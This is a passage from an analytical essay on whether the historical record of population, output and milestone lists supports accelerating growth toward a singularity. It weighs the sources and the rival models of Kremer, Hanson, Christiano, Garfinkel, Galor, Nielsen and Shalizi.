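Panov is more cautious than some of those who cite him. He says there is no exact method for selecting the events, calls his list a hypothesis, and warns that the formula cannot support serious predictions about the distant future or past. He still extends it back by one step, to the chemistry that came before life. The formula implies that this phase lasted 5 to 7 billion years, but on Earth it took less than 0.2 billion. To keep the formula, he proposes that the chemistry took place on older planets and that life reached Earth through space. A simpler reading is that the formula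 failed the first time he applied it to a period outside his list.

### Why milestones might come faster

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, offer a mechanism for the shrinking gaps. New things often combine old ones, as a printing press combines movable type with a screw press. With M existing elements there are 2^M − 1 possible combinations, so each new element roughly doubles the possibilities. Larger combinations are harder to realise, so the model gives a combination of i elements a weight of αⁱ, with α between 0 and 1. Adding all of them up gives, approximately,

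dM/dt = ν(1 + α)^M

where ν sets the time scale. Each new milestone multiplies the rate of further milestones by 1 + α. Writing ρ for that rate and β for the natural logarithm of 1 + α, the equation becomes dρ/dt = βρ², which is the hyperbola that Korotayev fitted. The estimates of α are 0.67 for the list of Modis and Kurzweil and 0.84 for Panov's.

The model also separates two patterns that Korotayev treats as aspects of one process. In the population formula, the number of people rises hyperbolically to infinity, whereas in the milestone lists, the rate of milestones rises hyperbolically and their total rises much more slowly, with the logarithm of the time remaining. Bellina and colleagues derive population growth from encounters between pairs of people, and milestones from combinations of every size. The similar end dates of 2027 and 2029 are therefore not evidence of a common cause.

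It is less clear that the mechanism fits the events. Modis's list includes the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, which was not a combination of earlier innovations. Combining innovations also does not always lead to a singularity. When the same researchers applied the idea to American patents, they found exponential growth, because the number of technologies available to combine had risen only linearly.

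Refitting the lists produced new end dates:

| List | Fit | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Panov | Panov | 2004 ± 15 |
| Panov | Korotayev | 2027 |
| Panov | Bellina and colleagues | 2016 ± 3 |
| Modis and Kurzweil | Korotayev | 2029 |
| Modis and Kurzweil | Bellina and colleagues | 2058 ± 18 |

Different methods can thus give singularity dates more than twenty years apart for the same events. Bellina and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on where the data end. Panov's list ends early, and they say this is why it gives a singularity date that has already passed.

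They also argue that the singularity results from treating time as continuous. When they calculate the milestones in Modis and Kurzweil's list one at a time, the next ones arrive around 2045 and 2065, the second of which is after the supposed end date. But this only postpones the singularity, because each gap is about two thirds of the one before. If the calculation is continued, infinitely many milestones still fall before about 2103.

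Korotayev does not expect an explosion either. Population growth stopped following its hyperbolic curve decades before the curve's end date, and he thinks the wider acceleration has begun to fade in the same way. He interprets the late 2020s as an inflection point, after which change slows down. The milestone curves support this reading no better than they support Kurzweil's forecast, since neither list contains an event after the 1990s.

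### What human history can supply by itself

Starting the count with humans removes the weakest comparisons. Other researchers can re-estimate population and output, whereas a list of milestones depends on its compiler's judgment. A single mechanism, people copying one another's ideas, could also plausibly explain the acceleration over the whole human period. Brains grew through natural selection, which works quite differently, so a similar speed-up in brain growth and human history might be a coincidence.

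Starting the count with humans leaves hardly any cases. Hanson's forecast loses its third jump and the count of sixteen doublings that gave the date of 2075. Anyone asking whether fast change is normal for evolving systems also loses the only other example on Earth.

Of the two human jumps, the 250-fold jump to farming is less certain, because the hunting era's growth rate comes from three uncertain population figures spread over two million years. The 60-fold jump to industry has much better evidence at its modern end, but its size still depends on how fast the farming economy grew, and whether it counts as a jump depends on whether that growth was steady.

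## How much is known about growth before 1500

Researchers know the average rate of population growth before 1500 much better than how that rate changed over time. The published estimates that the U.S. Census Bureau has collected range from 1 million to 10 million people in 10,000 BCE, and from 425 million to 540 million in 1500. Even the most extreme combinations of these estimates give average growth of 0.033% to 0.055% a year, or a doubling every 1,300 to 2,100 years.

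All three readings of history can accept that average, so the dispute between them depends on the population figures for the dates in between.

### Where the standard figures come from

Most countries held their first modern census in the 19th century or later. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, compared six series of world population and concluded that all rely on educated guesswork.

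For dates before 10,000 BCE, Kremer used figures that Edward Deevey published in 1960. Deevey estimated how much land people inhabited at each date and multiplied that area by the population densities of modern hunter-gatherers. This method shows slow population growth whenever people settle a new continent, even if their technology doesn't change.

For population from 10,000 BCE onwards, Kremer mostly followed the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who worked country by country. They were frank about their methods, and joked that they had occasionally "pulled figures out of the sky". Where they had no records, they guessed how many people an economy could support, or assumed that a country had grown at the same rate as a similar one. For example, they assumed that Afghanistan had half as many people as Iran at every date before 1900. For the period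 before 10,000 BCE, they drew partly on the density of present-day gorillas.

They defended their low figure for the year 1 partly by arguing that it fitted the exponentially rising curve that, they wrote, everyone agreed on. Using that figure to test whether growth was exponential is therefore partly circular.

Jean-Noël Biraben was just as candid about his 1980 series, writing that he had neither the means nor the time to go through the existing documents. He collected the published figures for each country, drew a curve through them guided by what he knew of the country's history, and extended the curve into the past.

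Newberry found that version 3.2 of HYDE, a Dutch database of the global environment, is essentially identical to McEvedy and Jones, though it looks more modern. The exceptions are better figures from the mid-20th century onwards and some regional estimates that could not be traced. Newberry still prefers HYDE to the other five.

These series often agree because their authors copied from one another. McEvedy and Jones relied on work from the 1940s, and Maddison, whose output estimates Roodman used, relied on McEvedy and Jones. Caldwell and Schindlmayr (2002), in *Historical Population Estimates*, trace even the consensus on figures after 1650 largely to one man, Walter Willcox. Willcox wanted to show that population grew in the 17th century, as evidence of the worldwide effect of European expansion, and they think this probably influenced his estimates.

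Population estimates for the early farming millennia have the weakest support. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel reports that Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE ultimately come, as far as he can tell, from "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier. This period covers more than four fifths of the time between 10,000 BCE and 1500. Kremer's seven figures for it are 4, 5, 7, 14, 27, 50 and 100 million. In his figures, the population almost exactly doubles every thousand years from 4000 to 1000 BCE, which looks more like a rule of thumb than a set of measurements. The Census Bureau's list has no alternative estimate for most of these dates.

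### Different sources, different histories

The choice of source changes the shape of the growth path as well as its details. The table gives average annual growth in per cent for three sets of figures. The second replaces Kremer's numbers from the year 1 onwards with Biraben's. The third comes from the curve that Yakovenko fitted to version 3.3 of HYDE, so it is smoother than the data.

| Period | Kremer | Kremer, then Biraben from 1 CE | Yakovenko's curve |
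|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.037 |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 0.071 | 0.079 | 0.043 |
| 1–1500 CE | 0.061 | 0.039 | 0.064 |

In Kremer's figures, growth jumps once and then stays roughly level, which broadly fits the growth-mode view. In Biraben's, it jumps and then falls by half. On Yakovenko's curve, growth rises gently throughout, which corresponds to an exponent B of about 0.15.

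The first and third columns differ mainly because of the early millennia. Yakovenko's curve gives about 23 million people in 5000 BCE and 49 million in 3000 BCE, compared with Kremer's 5 million and 14 million. So the close match Newberry found between HYDE and McEvedy and Jones cannot extend to those dates in the newer version. The choice of source therefore determines whether the data show a farming revolution or almost none.

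### Counting people by their charcoal

Archaeologists can estimate population trends without these guesses by dating charcoal, bone and seeds. These contain radioactive carbon that decays at a known rate, so a laboratory can estimate roughly when the plant or animal died. If more people leave more hearths and rubbish, a period with many dated samples probably had more inhabitants. Each date is uncertain, so researchers spread its probability over several decades or centuries and add up the probabilities for all the samples in a region. They interpret a rise in the total as population growth.

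This method estimates relative changes in population, not head counts. The raw totals need correcting because older material is more likely to have rotted or washed away, which makes growth over thousands of years look faster than it was.

Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, collected several results for foragers:

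| Region | Period (years ago) | Growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 5,000–0 | 0.04 |
| Wyoming and Colorado | 13,000–6,000 | 0.04 |
| South America | 14,000–6,000 | 0–0.13 |
| Kuril Islands | 2,500–2,000 | 0.2 |
| Big Horn Basin, Wyoming | five growth periods | 0.16–0.31 |

Archaeology's *Analysis Suggests Farming Not Responsible for Population Boom* reports that forager populations in Wyoming and Colorado grew by 0.041% a year, about as fast as European farming societies at the same time. This is evidence against the view that farming raised the growth rate. One of the researchers, Robert Kelly, suggests that the global climate or other biological factors regulated long-term growth for most of the past 12,000 years.

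At 0.041% a year, a population doubles every 1,700 years, whereas Hanson estimates that the hunting economy doubled about every 230,000 years. The higher rate can't have been normal for the whole hunting era, because a population of two growing at that rate would reach eight billion in about 54,000 years. It more likely reflects the warmer climate after the ice age. If so, part of the 250-fold jump in growth that Hanson attributes to farming may have come from the climate, which would have sped up growth among foragers too.

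In other regions, population did surge when farming arrived. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) finds that population in the central Mediterranean increased markedly about 8,100 years ago, when farming began there, and peaked some 600 years later. But forager populations could surge too. According to *Palaeodemographic modelling supports a population bottleneck during the Pleistocene-Holocene transition in Iberia* (2019), forager numbers in Iberia grew by up to 0.22% a year for a few centuries at most, starting around 10,200 years ago. Growth then slowed, and the population was roughly stable from 9,300 to 8,000 years ago.

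*Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (2025) fits a model of how farmers displaced foragers to radiocarbon dates from Denmark, Japan and Iberia, and reproduces most of the rises and falls. In all three places, the ratio between the two populations started at about 0.13 or 0.14, and the harm to foragers became noticeable at ratios of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. This resembles Hanson's picture of a small, fast-growing activity overtaking a large, slow one. Such a takeover can explain a jump when farming arrives, but it leaves open whether growth among established farmers then sped up.

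Garfinkel examined published graphs for a number of regions, and many showed a large, fairly brief spike followed by level or even falling population. The average growth rate over the few thousand years around a spike was often similar to the usual estimates for 1 to 1500 CE. If the growth rate were proportional to population, it should have been far higher by the later period. He considers the radiocarbon series among the best-grounded data and finds them at least weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth.

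### Why the radiocarbon evidence is disputed

Christiano doubts that the method can compare growth rates when people change how they live. A village of farmers may leave much more charcoal and pottery per person than a band of hunters, so the total amount of these remains could rise even if the population didn't. This objection is especially strong for the spikes, since they tend to coincide with such changes.

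He also questions how people interpret the spikes. Researchers often attribute them to the start of intensive agriculture, but in most cases the region already had farming, and he suspects that they date the start of intensive agriculture by when growth took off. A random process with gradual acceleration also produces occasional spurts, and a curve made of two exponentials will fit many of them. Garfinkel was unsure how to answer the first point and put the chance that radiocarbon data are almost useless for this dispute at about one in three.

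Anthropologists who count living foragers usually find growth of 1% to 3% a year, dozens of times the typical archaeological figure. At those rates, 100 people would become billions in less than 2,000 years, so fast growth must have alternated with crashes. Tallavaara and Jørgensen tested this idea with tax records, which suggest that it happened among the Sámi of northern Norway and Finland. One group in Finland grew quickly and then collapsed between 1645 and 1655, while officials noted hunger and a shortage of game.

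The two researchers simulated a population with cycles like these, drew 5,000 imaginary radiocarbon dates from it, and added them up in the usual way. The result did not show the booms and crashes, but it followed the long-term average.

This is mostly reassuring for the question of a singularity, which depends on the long-term average. But they explain that average by arguing that food supply capped forager populations, so long-term growth required a more productive environment. If they are right, population growth before farming reflects climate and provides little evidence about the feedback from people to ideas that Kremer proposes.

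### Genes and skeletons

Geneticists also infer when past populations grew by estimating when mutations in living people's DNA arose. Gignoux, Henn and Mountain used this method and found that agriculture brought a fivefold increase in the growth rate. That supports a jump, though one far smaller than Hanson's.

This method estimates "effective" population size, a statistical measure of genetic diversity that can move in the opposite direction from the number of people. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* gave the example of a farming tribe that wipes out a distant tribe and takes its land. The number of people may rise sharply, but diversity falls, so the effective population shrinks. Ancient DNA suggests that populations often replaced one another. Garfinkel, who had hoped the genetic data would roughly track growth, agreed that the data probably can't show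 trends in total population.

Skeletons from early farming cemeteries indicate that birth rates rose sharply. But death rates may have risen too, and researchers can't tell from the bones by how much.

### What the regression leaves open

Garfinkel's regression on the population series from 10,000 BCE to 1700 gave a confidence interval for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which is consistent with quite different histories. By Kremer's figures, population rose about 150-fold over that period. The table shows how much that increase would have changed the growth rate.

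| B | Growth rate in 1700 compared with 10,000 BCE |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | about a third as high |
| 0 | the same |
| 0.3 | 4.5 times as high |
| 0.5 | 12 times as high |
| 1 | 150 times as high |

A 150-fold rise would be visible even in bad data, so the regression can reject B = 1. A 4.5-fold rise spread over nearly 12,000 years is much harder to detect. In Kremer's series, growth is 0.19% a year in the 11th century, zero in the 13th and slightly negative in the 14th. Fluctuations of this size can hide a trend with B = 0.3, or create the appearance of one when B is zero.

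The result therefore gives no reason to prefer exponential growth over a mild hyperbola. The difference matters in the long run because even a curve with B = 0.3 ends in a singularity. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 lies just outside the interval, but his data include the industrial era, when the growth rate certainly rose.

As Garfinkel extended the series towards the present, B did not become significantly greater than zero until the series reached about 1750. He also found that an exponential curve fitted better than a hyperbola from 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution. But that hyperbola had B = 1, so the comparison is not evidence against smaller positive values of B.

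The interval also understates the uncertainty. It reflects only the scatter of the points around the fitted curve, and if McEvedy and Jones smoothed the early figures to look exponential, the regression will partly reflect their smoothing rather than actual growth. Garfinkel says the regression has little effect on his views.

### Running the growth backwards

Christiano thinks regression is the wrong tool, because it is so sensitive to noise in each period. He prefers to compare average growth over long stretches. Suppose population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have multiplied by

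5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000

With 170 million people at the end of those 10,000 years, there would have been only about 13,000 at the beginning. No estimate for 10,000 BCE is anywhere near that low, so growth must have sped up at some point.

No published series shows growth as high as fivefold, but the argument still holds with a lower figure. In Kremer's figures, population rises 3.6-fold by 1700. At that rate, it would have grown 1,800-fold over the earlier period, but it actually grew about 43-fold, from 4 million to 170 million.

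The weak point is the estimate of population in the year 1. A higher estimate means less growth afterwards and more growth before, and the exponent magnifies the first effect. Christiano himself noted that if population only doubled between the year 0 and 1500, the same calculation predicts 100-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years, which is much more plausible. The table repeats the calculation with different sources, starting from 4 million people in each case.

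| Source and end date | Population in year 1 (millions) | Growth from year 1 to end date | Same rate over the previous 10,000 years | Actual growth to year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer, 1700 | 170 | 3.6-fold | 1,800-fold | 43-fold |
| Kremer, 1500 | 170 | 2.5-fold | 450-fold | 43-fold |
| Biraben, 1700 | 255 | 2.7-fold | 320-fold | 64-fold |
| Biraben, 1500 | 255 | 1.8-fold | 51-fold | 64-fold |
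| United Nations, 1500 | 300 | 1.7-fold | 30-fold | 75-fold |

Growth sped up in the rows where the fourth number is larger than the fifth, and slowed down in the last two rows. If Kremer's other figures are kept and the series ends in 1500, the acceleration disappears once the population in the year 1 reaches about 231 million. That is 36% above his figure, but lower than the estimates of Biraben, Durand and the United Nations. By comparison, Garfinkel recalls that in the 1970s, estimates of China's population in that decade still differed by up to 15%.

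The end date matters almost as much. If the comparison runs to 1700, the population estimate for year 1 would have to be about 290 million for the acceleration to vanish. But the extra two centuries include the arrival of American crops in Europe and Asia, and may belong to the modern transition. Christiano agrees that a fair test of whether growth accelerated between the two revolutions should stop by 1500.

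The 10,000-year average also doesn't show when the acceleration happened. In Kremer's series, population barely grew before 5000 BCE, then grew slightly faster from 5000 BCE to the year 1 than from 1 to 1500. The calculation therefore mostly detects the spread of farming, which is already a jump in the growth-mode view. It provides little evidence that growth kept accelerating among farmers.

Christiano conceded that the figure for the year 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of two, enough to "totally kill any inference about growth rates". He added that discarding the figures for 1 to 1500 would also remove one of the main pieces of evidence against continuous acceleration, because they show slower growth than Roodman's model predicts.

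The slow growth of the first millennium is harder to explain away. If shocks are ignored, Roodman's curve implies growth of about 0.15% a year between the years 1 and 1000, enough to multiply population by 4.5. At that rate, the world would have had to start with 57 million to 77 million people to reach the published estimates of 254 million to 345 million for the year 1000. The lowest published estimate for the year 1 is 170 million.

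## The case for a single transition

Estimates for the years before 1500 are too poor to show whether growth was accelerating, so the acceleration around the Industrial Revolution is the only one that everyone in this debate accepts. On the single-transition view, the economy began to work differently during that period, and the acceleration need not be part of a longer trend of accelerating growth.

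Garfinkel leans towards the single-transition view and gave his reasons in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. In his account, some barrier fell or a new feedback loop began, and a slow-growing economy became a fast-growing one within a few centuries. He calls this a phase transition, a term physicists use for changes such as water turning into steam.

Hanson also believes in jumps in growth, but Garfinkel's view does not require growth to have been steady before the single transition. His best guess is that earlier growth was irregular, with a rough upper limit on its speed.

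### What might have held farming economies back

Garfinkel lists seven ways in which farming economies differed from industrial ones. Most output came from agriculture. Nearly all energy came from plants, which people ate, burned or fed to animals. Goods and messages travelled no faster than wind or animals could carry them. Most people were poor, uneducated and largely unfree. Modern financial, legal and political institutions did not exist. Many people despised commerce or did not believe in progress. Organised research contributed almost nothing to growth.

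Energy is the easiest of these to measure. Food, fodder and firewood all need land, so a country that relies on them cannot expand its energy supply for long. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, reproduce the historian E. A. Wrigley's estimates for England and Wales, in petajoules a year:

| Year | Coal | All other sources | Coal's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1560 | 7 | 58 | 11% |
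| 1700 | 84 | 85 | 50% |
| 1750 | 141 | 90 | 61% |
| 1800 | 409 | 108 | 79% |
| 1850 | 1,689 | 146 | 92% |

Energy sources other than coal grew only 2.5-fold in almost three centuries, which supports the idea of a ceiling. But the escape was slow. Coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700, mainly as heat, long before steam engines could turn much of it into motion. Garfinkel himself thinks coal mattered little for growth until the 19th century, so coal cannot explain why world growth rose between 1500 and 1800.

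His other evidence comes from comparing countries. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, although the two began with similar people and technology. Bad institutions can therefore hold growth far below what is possible, and every country before 1800 may have had an obstacle of this kind. The comparison is suggestive, but South Korea could copy existing technology from richer countries, while Britain in 1800 had no country to catch up with.

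The Industrial Revolution also began in a small place. China had perhaps 30 times Britain's population and comparable technology, but historians usually credit it with negligible technical progress in the same period. Income growth was local even within Europe. *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* (2025) finds sustained growth between 1300 and 1800 in England, the Netherlands and Belgium, but stagnation in Italy, Spain and Portugal.

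Christiano does not see this as a problem. A model of world growth does not predict which region will lead, and he guesses that a forecast of the takeoff date made from the year 1000 with Roodman's model would be uncertain by 500 to 1,000 years. A lag of a few centuries between Britain and China would then be ordinary random variation. This is a fair defence, but it means the model leaves out most of what historians of the Industrial Revolution want to explain.

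### How several causes could change together

Garfinkel cites the economic historian Robert Allen for one possible explanation of why so many things changed at about the same time. In Allen's account, expanding trade brought a boom to England, especially in textiles, and wages became unusually high. Employers therefore had more to gain from labour-saving machines. England also had cheap coal, and work in trade and manufacturing encouraged people to learn to read and calculate. Together these conditions made it profitable to develop steam technology and, later, to pay for systematic research. Growth had depended on trade and would probably have faded, but invention allowed it to continue and spread abroad.

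Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, argues that the new feedback was between theoretical and practical knowledge, which began to improve each other in the 18th century. For example, science can suggest a better machine, which then raises new scientific questions. Koschnick (2025), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, tested this on about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. He used a language model to measure how innovative each text was and how much it drew on other fields.

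In the early 17th century, practical works that drew on theory and theoretical works that drew on practice were no more innovative than other works, or were less so. The relationship became positive around 1740. Borrowing from fields such as poetry, drama and travel writing showed no similar pattern, which makes a general change in writing style a less likely explanation.

This is the best quantitative evidence that a feedback loop started at roughly the right time. But Koschnick describes a gradual tipping over 140 years rather than a sudden switch. The measure also captures whether borrowing was associated with innovation, not how much knowledge people produced, so it cannot show how much the loop added to growth.

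### A takeoff without a change in the rules

A transition does not have to come from an outside shock. In Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, it follows from two ways of making the same good, which one can think of as farms and factories:

farms: Y = A_F · K^φ · N^μ · L^(1−φ−μ)

factories: Y = A_S · K^θ · N^(1−θ)

Here Y is output, K is capital, N is labour and L is land, which only farms need. Farm productivity, A_F, and factory productivity, A_S, each grow at a fixed rate. At first factories are too unproductive to cover their costs, so everybody farms. Better farming leads to more people, while wages and the return on capital stay constant. A factory's costs therefore do not rise as A_S grows, so factories must eventually become profitable. For example, if their productivity starts at a fiftieth of the necessary level and grows by 0.5% a year, the first factory opens after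 about 780 years.

Workers and capital then move to the factories, where additional workers don't have to share a fixed amount of land, and income per person starts to rise. Hansen and Prescott point to the declining importance of land in the United States, where the value of farmland fell from 88% of a year's output in 1870 to 9% in 1990.

This model produces a true single transition. Population has no effect on invention, so the growth rate stays flat until the first factory opens. The model's weakness is that factory technology has to improve for centuries before anyone uses it, which is similar to the problem Roodman found in Hanson's model. It is easier to believe a milder version, in which small industries could have improved for a long time without much effect on total output. In the discussion of Garfinkel's work, the economic historian Anton Howes remarked that an astonishing advance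 in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have affected total output, because agriculture made up most of the economy.

### Where the takeoff depends on a long acceleration

*Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) adds education to Kremer's loop, in which a larger population produces faster technical progress. Children can learn all they need by watching their parents when technology hardly changes, but schooling becomes worthwhile when it changes quickly. Educated children then improve technology even faster.

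An example with invented numbers shows why this produces a takeoff. Suppose that, without schooling, technology improves by 0.1% a year for every 100 million people. Parents start paying for schooling once progress exceeds 0.5% a year. Each additional 0.1 percentage point of progress brings enough schooling to raise the no-schooling rate of progress by 15%.

| Population (millions) | Progress without schooling (% a year) | Progress with schooling (% a year) |
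|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 550 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 600 | 0.60 | 1.50 |

When population grows by a fifth, from 500 to 600 million, progress triples. The model's rules stay the same, but someone extrapolating from the economy up to 500 million would badly underestimate what came next. In the full model, faster progress first raises both incomes and population growth, then brings on the demographic transition.

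Galor (2024), in *Unified Growth Theory*, compares the growth process to water in a kettle, which heats steadily for a long time before it boils. He rejects the idea that the Industrial Revolution was an external shock, because productivity rose only gradually in its early phases. His theory therefore overlaps heavily with the continuous-acceleration view, and both predict that the growth rate rises with population before the threshold.

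The gradual early acceleration that he compares to a warming kettle is hard to find in his own figures. He puts world population at 2.4 million in 10,000 BCE, 188 million in the year 1 and 295 million in the year 1000. Those numbers imply average growth of about 0.04% a year both before and after the year 1, although the population was far larger in the later period.

Galor also proposes a loop that doesn't depend on the number of people. Families that invested more in each child may have left more descendants, which would have spread the habit. In a study of nearly half a million descendants of settlers in Quebec between 1608 and 1800, founders with moderately large families ended up with more descendants than those with the largest. This fits the idea, but a frontier colony with plenty of land is weak evidence for what happened over ten thousand years of crowded farming.

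### How sharp was the break in England?

England has the best records for checking when growth began. Bouscasse and colleagues used the Black Death, which killed much of the population and raised wages, to estimate how much a larger population lowers wages. They then treated any wage increase that population changes did not explain as a sign of higher productivity.

In the 1630s, England had almost exactly the same population and real wages as in 1300, which suggests productivity had not grown in more than three centuries. After that, population and wages rose together. The full estimates show no productivity growth before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. Much of the faster growth in output during the Industrial Revolution came from land becoming less important, as Hansen and Prescott's model would suggest, rather than from faster productivity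 growth.

These results favour a transition, but one that took more than two centuries. They are weaker evidence against a smooth acceleration than they appear, because the method assumes that average productivity growth is constant between two breaks and fixes the second break at 1810. The slow growth that Kremer's population data imply for 1200 to 1500 also lies within the margin of error.

Older figures show a much sharper change. In the data Hansen and Prescott used, British output per hour rose by only 2% in the 80 years to 1780, then by 44% in the next 40. Later research found more growth before the Industrial Revolution and less during it. Estimates of when the transition began now range from about 1300 for incomes in north-western Europe, through 1600 for English productivity, to near 1700 for Yakovenko's break in world population.

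### Christiano's objections

Christiano accepts that the switch from foraging to farming could have caused a jump in growth, because one way of getting food replaced another. He is more doubtful that industry caused one. If seven separate factors raise growth and each changes on its own schedule, total growth will rise gradually. More factors should make the rise more gradual, unless something makes them all change at once.

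Garfinkel replied that we can know that several things changed within the same few centuries without knowing why. He added that the causes influenced one another, as in Allen's account, but conceded that such accounts leave something mysterious. Christiano answered that the list then adds nothing to the argument, because their disagreement is about whether the changes came together.

The English dates give each of them some support. Productivity began to grow around 1600, coal supplied half of the country's energy by 1700, and theory and practice began to reinforce each other around 1740. Mass schooling came last. According to Galor and Weil, people born in England and Wales in 1801–1805 averaged 2.3 years of schooling, compared with 9.1 for those born around 1900. These changes were spread over three centuries, so they do not look like one sudden change, but three centuries is short compared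 with the roughly 900 years the farming economy took to double.

Christiano also objected that growth was already speeding up between 1500 and 1800. By Galor and Weil's figures, output in Western Europe grew by 0.3% a year from 1500 to 1700 and 0.6% a year from 1700 to 1820. He argued that if conditions before the supposed tipping point had already produced a large acceleration, forecasters most need to understand that acceleration.

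Garfinkel attributes much of this population growth to the exchange of crops with the Americas. Potatoes and maize grew on land unsuitable for wheat or rice, so Europe and Asia could suddenly feed many more people. The exchange happened once, and might have happened at another time or not at all. His best example is China, where the population grew enormously in the 18th century. According to estimates he cites, China's industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and income per person fell by about a quarter, which suggests that the population grew because of more food rather than more invention.

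Garfinkel also notes that fast growth had come and gone before. McEvedy and Jones estimate that China's population doubled between 1000 and 1200, while Europe's grew by only about 50% between 1500 and 1700. These estimates are no more reliable than the others in their atlas, but they are reason to be wary of treating every surge as the start of an acceleration. Garfinkel admits that the crop exchange could also count as a result of technical progress.

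### How much should simplicity count?

Christiano and Hanson also disagree about which explanation is more probable before anyone looks at the data. Christiano prefers continuous acceleration because it needs fewer parameters than Hanson's series of three exponentials. Suppose a model has two extra parameters, each with ten equally likely values. Each combination of values then gets a hundredth of the model's initial probability, and would have to fit the data a hundred times better to make up for it.

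The principle is sound, but it is a weaker objection to a single transition than to Hanson's model. A single transition needs five numbers: a starting size, two growth rates, a date and a duration. A hyperbola needs only three, but to cover the whole record it also needs a date in the 20th century when it stopped applying and a growth rate for the years since, which brings its total to five.

Garfinkel doubts that simplicity is a good guide here. When a growth rate has recently risen sharply, a hyperbola will often be the simplest curve that fits tolerably, but he expects it to forecast badly because most such rises are one-off changes. For example, a hyperbola would fit the population of a village that grew slowly for centuries and then quickly after a railway arrived quite well, but that would be no reason to expect the population to approach infinity. He would also be surprised if one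 equation with a few fixed numbers described ten thousand years of such varied economies.

Another commenter answered that complicated details can still add up to a simple pattern. The timing of electricity, modern chemistry and computers depended on many accidents, yet growth in the leading economies has stayed roughly constant. The example shows that a simple law is possible, but that law describes steady growth rather than acceleration.

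Part of the disagreement is over how to weigh different periods. If accelerations are equally likely in any century, the 11,500 years before 1500 should get about 96% of the weight in a record that starts in 10,000 BCE. If they tend to come after a certain number of doublings, those years matter much less. Population doubled about seven times before 1500, and world output has doubled about eight times since. Christiano counts in doublings, so a long flat stretch in ancient times troubles him less than it troubles Garfinkel. Garfinkel claims only that the two accounts are at least comparably plausible.

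### Was there a takeoff at all?

Nielsen goes much further than Christiano and denies that anything unusual happened. In *Puzzling properties of the historical growth rate of income per capita explained* (2016), he fits a hyperbola with B = 1 to Maddison's figures for world output and concludes that the Industrial Revolution did not change the path of growth. He accuses Galor of inventing the takeoff by presenting the data badly. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) makes the same claim about Western Europe and even the United Kingdom.

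His curve fits better than one might expect. The table compares the average growth it implies with the growth rates from Roodman's series.

| Period | Nielsen's curve (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 1870–1913 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 1913–1950 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 1950–1970 | 6.0 | 4.9 |

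Other plots give a similar impression. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports that the Industrial Revolution is almost exactly on trend in a crude graph of output against doubling time, though the paper takes no firm position.

Nielsen's curve fits the data closely up to 1970, but it does so by rising toward infinity in 1979, and no such explosion happened. A slightly different version in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015), fitted to the years 1000 to 1955, reaches infinity in 1972. The first curve's largest error before 1970 is from 1870 to 1913, when industry was spreading and actual growth was nearly twice as fast as the curve implies.

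His main graph plots 1 divided by output, which would also make a takeoff hard to see. On his curve, more than four fifths of the fall since the year 1000 had happened by 1820, so all later growth, however fast, has to fit into the bottom sixth of the graph.

He also argues mathematically that the growth rate of income per person must rise smoothly, because it is the difference between the growth rates of output and population, which both rise smoothly. But the difference between two smoothly rising rates can fall. If output growth rises from 1% to 2% while population growth rises from 0.2% to 1.5%, growth in income per person falls from 0.8% to 0.5%. The difference does rise smoothly for the two curves he fitted, but this is a property of those curves and cannot show that the data contain no spurt.

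Even those curves imply that growth in world income per person rose from about 0.07% a year in 1700 to 0.75% in 1913. Most economists would call an elevenfold increase in the growth rate over two centuries a takeoff, whether or not it fits a smooth curve. A perfect fit would not show that the Industrial Revolution had no effect, since growth might have stayed on the curve only because people invented steam engines and factories.

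Nielsen is also less committed to one process than he sounds. He attributes hyperbolic growth to a single mechanism, but he needed three separate curves to fit population since 10,000 BCE, with a long slowdown after the first.

### A singularity that is already over

If history contains one great break, that break may have been the singularity. The statistician Cosma Shalizi suggested this in a short blog post that he called a "semi-crank pet notion". *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (Shalizi, 2010) identifies the singularity as the Industrial Revolution, or the long 19th century, and says it was over by the end of 1918.

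He finds that the period had every feature people expect of a future singularity. Technology grew quickly and unpredictably, life changed in profoundly disorienting ways, distance mattered far less, and people embraced a fusion with machines. Even the vast inhuman intelligence has a counterpart in markets and bureaucracies, which process information on an enormous scale and involve more and more of the world.

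DeLong (2013) adds an economic argument in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*. Before 1800, he writes, an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning, so economic history was mostly background to the rest of history. Since about 1750, changes in how people produce and consume have driven the rest of history. He divides this later period at 1870, with the British Industrial Revolution opening up the possibilities and the years from 1870 to 2010 setting the patterns in which people are likely to live.

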